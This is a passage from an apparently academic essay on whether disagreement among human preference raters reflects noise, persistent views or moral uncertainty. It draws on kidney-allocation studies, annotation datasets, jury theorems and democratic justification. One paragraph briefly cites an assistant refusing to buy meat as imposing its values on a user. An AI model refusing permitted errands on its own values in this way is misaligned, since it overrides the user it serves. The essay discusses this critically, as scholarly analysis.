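Boerstler and colleagues published figures detailed enough for a rough estimate of persistent disagreement. In their case S2C1, Patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant, has two elderly dependents, has waited five years, is of normal weight and could work 10 hours a week afterwards. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one elderly dependent, has waited seven years, is overweight and could work 30 hours a week.

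Participants chose A 63.2% of the time and B 36.8%. Two answers from different people therefore disagree with probability

2 × 0.632 × 0.368 = 0.465.

If a person's stability is s, two of that person's answers disagree with probability 2s(1 − s). Mean stability was 85.8%, with a standard deviation of 14.1 percentage points. The average of s² is the squared mean plus the variance, so the average rate at which people disagree with themselves is

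2 × (0.858 − 0.858² − 0.141²) = 0.204.

The persistent share of the variance in labels is then 1 − 0.204/0.465, or about 56%. The same calculation works for other cases in the second experiment.

| Case | Chose Patient A | Mean stability (standard deviation) | Two people disagree | One person's answers disagree | Persistent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2U1 (easy) | 99.2% | 99.0% (3.8) | 1.6% | 1.7% | About 0% |
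| S2C1 | 63.2% | 85.8% (14.1) | 46.5% | 20.4% | 56% |
| S2C2 | 52.9% | 86.4% (14.4) | 49.8% | 19.4% | 61% |
| S2C3 | 71.9% | 87.9% (14.5) | 40.4% | 17.1% | 58% |

The little disagreement on the easy case looks like rater noise. On the controversial cases, somewhat more than half the variance is persistent, so it would be wrong to average away all the disagreement or to attribute all of it to conflicting views.

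This is an approximate calculation from published averages, and it has several biases. A limited number of repeats makes people look more consistent than they are, because a person who answers n times will, on average, show only (n − 1)/n of their true rate of self-disagreement. Most participants in the analysis saw each repeated case between 10 and 20 times, and correcting for this lowers the persistent share for S2C1 from 56% to between 51% and 54%. Memory of earlier answers would also make the 56% too high, especially as each case appeared twice in a session, while real changes of mind over the two weeks would make it too low. The researchers also excluded people who dropped out early and sessions in which someone failed an attention check, so ordinary raters are probably less consistent than these participants.

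Without the repeats, the vote on S2C1 would have fit any τ from 0 to 0.93. The repeats give an estimate of 0.52. But participants couldn't decline, so by the limits given earlier, up to 41% of the answers could still have come from people with no preference. With both thresholds at 0.15, a developer would know not to denoise but not whether to personalise or ask.

### Raters who are torn

The main risk in using repeated answers this way is that a person torn between two values can also answer inconsistently. Suppose each rater, like the developer, has a credence of one half in the welfare theory and one half in the honesty theory. A rater might think mostly of the dying father's comfort on Monday and pick M, then think mostly of the lie on Thursday and pick P.

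If everyone answers like this, people disagree with themselves as often as with each other, so τ is 0. Since they always choose a reply, α appears to be 0 too. The developer would therefore denoise, even though the raters' inconsistency comes entirely from moral uncertainty, and the reward model would learn very precisely that M and P are equally good.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a view, well known in research on political opinion, that people hold a range of considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. The paper calls the result a constructed preference and distinguishes it from a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no view. If a rater gives very different scores to a routine greeting, the scores probably reflect a non-attitude. If the question involves several legitimate considerations, the paper recommends interpreting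 inconsistent answers with caution instead of discarding them.

The kidney studies contain some evidence that inconsistency reflects more than carelessness. In the 2024 data, participants took longer when they went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 for S2C2. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each participant gave to each characteristic, and used those weights to score the patients. In the controversial cases, participants were less consistent when the two patients' scores were close, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores.

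However, close scores do not prove that a person is torn. Under the Bradley–Terry model, random error of a constant size reverses close decisions more often than clear ones. Boerstler and colleagues also suggest that some participants may be indifferent when the scores are close. An indifferent person could pick a different patient each time without changing their values. Their answers can be identical to a torn person's, although only the torn person has moral doubt to resolve.

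### Changing decision rules

Another possibility is that people change how they decide. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second experiment, the predictions of models of the same person from different sessions matched on 79.6% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people.

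Much of that instability came from limited data. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule and trained models on them in the same way, the models still disagreed on 11.4% of pairs. The simulated answers were perfectly consistent, so this disagreement was estimation noise from learning a rule from one session of about 60 answers. Models trained on real participants' answers disagreed on 20.4% of pairs, which suggests that those answers varied in ways a single fixed rule would not produce.

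Keswani and colleagues divided 404 participants by whether each person's answers and fitted model were more or less stable than the median. The 147 people who were stable in both respects tended to rely increasingly on their most important characteristic. They may have worked out what they thought, or they may have been tired and found a shortcut. Another 55 gave unstable answers but had relatively stable models. They weighed many characteristics in every session, as one might expect from people with settled values facing close decisions.

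The largest group, with 153 people, was unstable in both respects. The weight they gave to different characteristics changed from session to session, but they also answered faster than the group of 55, so some may just have been less careful. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough to tell a legitimate change of view from an arbitrary one, even when the same person answers over several sessions. A developer would want to learn only from legitimate changes.

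The first group also illustrates the opposite mistake. A person with serious moral doubts might settle on a rule such as "always save the most years of life" just to get through 60 cases. The answers would then be perfectly consistent despite the person's doubts, and any difference from other people's answers would count as persistent disagreement.

### Asking for reasons

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people about similar decisions for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* Two of the cases came from the 2024 experiments, where many participants had changed their answers. The interviewees were also divided; 14 chose Patient A in one case and 12 did in the other.

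The interviewees' explanations suggest that some of their difficulty in deciding cases was moral. They found cases harder when two of their values conflicted, such as helping the person who would gain most and helping the person in most urgent need. Several were uneasy about favouring patients with dependents, because that seemed unfair to people without children. During the interviews, 4 of the 20 changed an opinion they had already given.

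Six people expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence in their decisions, but not all of this was moral uncertainty. Some said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Someone who wants to know whether a patient's obesity has a genetic cause is uncertain about a fact, and perhaps also about how much responsibility should matter, so a single inconsistent answer can reflect both kinds of uncertainty.

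The interviews are good evidence that value conflicts occur, but 20 people are too few to estimate how often. People's accounts of their own decisions can also be unreliable. In the study with 404 participants, those with the most stable answers tended to name more characteristics as important than their choices reflected.

Treating all inconsistency as noise can have large consequences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted the mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The new verdicts are probably better if those annotators were careless, but if they were torn, removing them excluded people who saw both sides and gave more influence to those who were certain.

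Letting raters decline to choose would help if torn raters used the option. A developer could add a button for "I can see a strong case for both", separate from "equally good", and count the torn raters who chose it instead of mistaking their answers for noise. Under Saravanan and colleagues' rule, a high count would be a reason to ask more questions. Some torn raters would still pick a reply because they feel they ought to decide.

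A developer could also ask raters to compare M and P in three versions of the question, repeating each one. The first is the usual question, the second asks them to consider only the father's comfort, and the third asks them to consider only honesty. Someone who always picks M for comfort and P for honesty, but wavers on the usual question, is unsure how to weigh the two values. A careless rater would waver on all three versions. An indifferent rater might have no clear preference on any of them, and would decline to choose if the form allowed it. This design works only if the developer has correctly guessed which values conflict.

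## When disagreement between raters is evidence of moral uncertainty

Suppose repeated questions show that half the raters always choose M, the kind lie, and half always choose P, the plain truth. We need a further argument to show that this split should make the developer morally uncertain.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral disagreement is a reason for moral uncertainty. On many moral questions, equally intelligent, well-read and reflective people reach different answers. Someone on one side should therefore allow a reasonable chance that the other side is right. The others may have had experiences or heard arguments that would change this person's mind, and either side may be biased or have reasoned badly. Similarly, if two diners add up a bill in their heads and get different totals, each should think it quite likely that the mistake is their own.

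But the diners are adding up the same bill, they are about equally good at arithmetic, and neither copied the other's total. Raters may meet none of these conditions.

### What raters disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged the same pairs of replies. Leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators favoured opposite replies in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read samples of these split cases and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per case. The table omits two causes that each applied to at most 5% of cases.

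| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |

Most of these causes of disagreement have little to do with morality. One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and annotators split over a 356-word reply and a 53-word one. When another user told the chatbot to pretend to be a database server, one reply described such a server and the other started acting like one. Both are reasonable readings of the request. The safety cases come closer to a moral dispute. When a user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one reply rejected the idea and the other listed some methods.

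Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than error. They inferred this from reading the replies, without asking the same annotators again, so some of the disagreement may still be rater noise. Even where they are right, the raters may differ over something like whether they prefer short answers, which is no reason to doubt a moral theory.

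The same gap appears in a wider debate about whether disagreement is noise or signal, which Xu and Jurgens (2026) review in *Beyond Consensus*. Older methods assume that each item has one true label and estimate how often each annotator gets it wrong. If 70% of the raters were welfare raters and the items were many questions like M against P, such a method would tend to treat the majority's answers as true and the honesty raters as unreliable. Many newer methods predict each annotator's answers instead. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) treat disagreement as noise or signal depending on the task. If annotators disagree about how often a name occurs in a document, somebody has miscounted. If they disagree about whether a text is sexist, they are drawing on their own experiences and beliefs, and the developer should keep the disagreement.

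In this debate, "signal" means any stable difference between people, including a preference for bullet points. Some of these differences are moral. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. Other differences may come from knowledge. For example, members of a community label its gang-related language differently from academic annotators, perhaps because they know what the words mean there.

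Raters could split over M for similar reasons. One might expect the dying father to see through the lie. Another might think the task is to please the woman who asked. A third might have told a parent a similar lie and want it to have been acceptable. The developer could reduce the first two problems by explaining the task, telling every rater what is known about M's effects, and asking again. If a 50:50 split then became 80:20, much of the original disagreement was not moral. The remaining 20% could still include raters with a personal interest in the answer.

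### When everyone agrees

Agreement can mislead too. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Every juror sees the same hair, so adding jurors doesn't help. They prove that, as a jury of competent jurors grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

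Similarly, suppose raters who grew up with the same moral teaching all choose M because the teaching approves of kind lies, and the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the teaching is right. The persistent variance among raters is zero, but the developer's credence in the welfare theory should be 0.8, so M still has a variance between theories of 0.8 × 0.2 × (8 − 4)² = 2.56.

Instructions can also produce agreement. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose researchers focused on getting annotators to agree. The annotators agreed, but the results put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. If a labelling guide told raters to reward comfort above all, they would vote almost unanimously for M, and the developer would learn only that they had followed the guide.

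Agreement between raters is still some evidence that a view is correct. MacAskill and colleagues think it reasonable to be highly confident that killing an innocent adult is normally wrong, a view that most people share. But we also have reason to expect some widely shared views to be mistaken. *Value uncertainty* suggests that anyone who approves of the past extension of moral concern to new groups might expect further reflection to extend it again. It might then include beings that today's raters all ignore.

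### From a 70:30 split to a credence

Suppose that exactly one of the two theories is true and that the developer starts with a credence of one half in each. The developer then finds that 70 of 100 raters choose M because they accept the welfare theory, and 30 choose P because they accept the honesty theory. The credence the developer should now have in the welfare theory depends on how the raters reached their views, and is not necessarily 0.7.

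They might be independent judges, as in the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it assumes that voters are competent and independent, and it concludes that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. If each judge is right with probability c, then h votes for a theory and k against it multiply the odds that it is true by

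(c / (1 − c))^(h − k).

For a given c, only the margin h − k matters, as List emphasises in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*. A vote of 52 to 48 is therefore as informative as one of 7 to 3.

| Probability that each judge is right | Credence after 7 to 3 | After 52 to 48 | After 70 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| 55% | 69% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 84% | 84% | Over 99.99% |

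The developer can't measure c, because moral questions have no answer key. Romeijn and Atkinson show in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* that when c is unknown, the size of the group matters as well as the margin. For example, if every value of c from 50% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, a vote of 7 to 3 gives a credence of 89% in the majority's theory. A vote of 52 to 48 has the same margin but gives only 65%, because such an even split suggests that the judges are little better than chance. If c could be below 50%, the developer can't be sure which theory the vote supports.

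Suppose instead that all 100 raters took their view from one advice columnist, who is right about such questions 60% of the time. Each rater remembers the columnist's verdict correctly with probability 70%. The 70:30 vote leaves almost no doubt that the columnist approves of M, but the credence in the welfare theory should be only 0.6, even with a million raters.

The share of raters who choose an answer can be exactly the right credence in it. If 70 of 100 raters choose an answer, one of the 100 knows which answer is right, the other 99 toss coins, and the developer has no idea who is who, there is a 70% chance that the one who knows is among the 70. The same share would give the same credence in a panel of any size, but few real panels are like this.

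| How the 70:30 split arose | Credence in the welfare theory | Mean of M | M's variance between theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent judges, each right 55% of the time | 0.9997 | 8.0 | 0.005 |
| One columnist, right 60% of the time | 0.6 | 6.4 | 3.84 |
| One rater who knows, 99 who guess | 0.7 | 6.8 | 3.36 |

Under the expected-choiceworthiness rule, M wins because its mean is higher than N's 6 in every row. If the columnist were right only 40% of the time, M's mean would be 5.6, and N would win with the same vote.

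A share of 70% does measure how likely a randomly chosen rater is to prefer M. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to report this probability. One training method reduced the mean squared error of a model's estimates from 0.1255 to 0.0764. The "raters" were a stronger language model playing randomly chosen characters, so the test doesn't show how well the method predicts real people. Even a perfect prediction would describe only raters' preferences, so it would still be correct if all 70 raters who preferred M were morally mistaken.

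### Adjusting the shares to the situation

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) uses shares as credences but adjusts them for each situation and each action. Surveys usually ask about simplified cases with known consequences. Someone who favours judging by consequences in those cases may not favour it when nobody can predict the consequences.

In Szabo and Modgil's example, a small firefighting robot enters a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a store of scarce insulin in the left room or an unconscious patient in the right room. In the population, 60% favour utilitarianism and 40% favour a rule of rescuing anyone in immediate danger. The insulin matters most if the blockade continues, but the robot has too little time and computing power to predict this well. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 when the robot evaluates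 the left room. This gives utilitarianism 0.06 and the rescue rule 0.4, which become 0.13 and 0.87 when rescaled so that they sum to 1. For the right room, the credences stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

Using different credences for different actions can lead the robot to reject an option that every theory prefers. In a second version, one theory scores the left room 1 and the right room 0, and the other scores them 4 and 3. The adjusted credences are 0.6 and 0.4 for the left room, but 0.13 and 0.87 for the right. The left room's total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2 and the right room's is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot chooses the right room. Szabo and Modgil accept this result as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They don't claim that people adjust their credences by this formula or that agents should.

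The doubt about the blockade is doubt about a fact, so it is better to include it in each theory's estimate of how good it would be to save the insulin than in the credences. Once the robot corrects those estimates, both theories might favour the right room, and the paradox would disappear.

Adjusting the credences can also hide moral uncertainty. Suppose M's effect on the father were hard to predict, and the developer multiplied the welfare theory's credence by 0.1 when evaluating M. After rescaling, that credence would fall from 0.5 to 0.09, and M's variance between theories would fall from 4 to 1.32. The developer would seem less morally uncertain only because they knew less about the father.

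### Disagreement as a reason for a fair procedure

So far, we have treated raters' judgments as evidence of a moral truth. On a rival view, raters are people with a claim to be consulted. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines the case for this view. Disagreement among reasonable people leaves developers unsure what is right, so they can't justify a chatbot's values by showing that they are correct. A fair procedure among everyone affected might provide a political justification instead. The 70% would then matter because of how many people it represents, whether or not it is evidence that they are right.

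Steingrüber and Baum think that the strongest argument for a democratic procedure is the danger of coercion. An assistant that refuses to buy meat imposes values its user may not share. But this is coercive only if the user has no easy alternative, just as a vegan supermarket coerces nobody who can shop elsewhere. Letting users choose among differently trained assistants could therefore prevent coercion without a vote. Democratic procedures also rest on moral assumptions, such as the equality of votes, and the values that everyone can accept may be too few to guide a chatbot. Experts might answer that expected choiceworthiness already justifies a choice under moral uncertainty. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation.

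Collecting preference data is not in itself democratic. Steingrüber and Baum describe RLHF as a technique for putting values into a system, whoever chooses them. Raters who compare M with P have not agreed to settle the question for anyone else, and they may not resemble the people affected.

The developer's task differs between the two readings. If the vote is evidence of moral truth and justifies a credence of 0.7, M's mean is 6.8, and a developer following the expected-choiceworthiness rule sends M even to users who share the minority's view. A good argument for the honesty theory could change that. If the disagreement calls for a fair procedure, the people affected might agree to let each user choose, or to use the truthful compromise that the orchard is in good hands. The parties to that negotiation would be people rather than moral theories. Deducting points from M for its variance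 would be a poor substitute, because neither side would have a say.

The father is a problem for the democratic reading because the lie would deceive him, and nobody can consult him about it without revealing it. The argument from coercion does little to protect him, because it concerns users whose freedom the chatbot restricts. The developer may still have to judge whether the lie would wrong the father.

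### Moral uncertainty without moral facts

Someone who denies that there are moral facts can still be unsure what they would value if they knew more. In *Value uncertainty*, Betty doesn't care about the wellbeing of octopuses but would if she learned more about their nervous systems. Other people's judgements can help with this kind of doubt. If most people who started with the developer's outlook came to accept M after long reflection, the developer has some reason to expect that they would too. But if reflection would leave people with different values, there is no common answer that a 70:30 vote could be evidence for, and the case for a fair procedure is stronger.

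A person can also be certain of two values that conflict. *Value uncertainty* describes Dana, who cares about both maximising welfare and respecting rights, and who would be mistaken to look for the one she "really" holds. If the developer is like Dana and gives comfort and honesty equal weight, M is certainly worth 6. The one-half assigned to each value is then a weight instead of a credence, so M has no variance to penalise.

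Moral uncertainty is harder to explain for non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgements are desires or similar attitudes instead of beliefs. People can be unsure whether an act is a grave wrong, or certain that it is a minor one. An account of moral judgement therefore has to measure both confidence and importance, but a simple desire has only one strength. MacAskill and colleagues consider three proposals:

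- James Lenman equates confidence with how strongly a person believes that an improved version of themselves would approve. This leaves no room for doubt about whether the improved self's approval is a good guide to what is right.
- Michael Ridge adds the strength of the person's desire to follow such an adviser, relative to their other desires. A growing desire for ice cream would then make someone less certain that lying is wrong.
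- Andrew Sepielli measures confidence by how strongly a person favours blaming an act, and importance by how severe the blame would be. But depression could weaken the first attitude without making the person any less sure.

MacAskill and colleagues count these difficulties against non-cognitivism, since people plainly have moral doubts. A non-cognitivist developer can hesitate over M, but it is unclear what a credence of one half in the honesty theory would measure.
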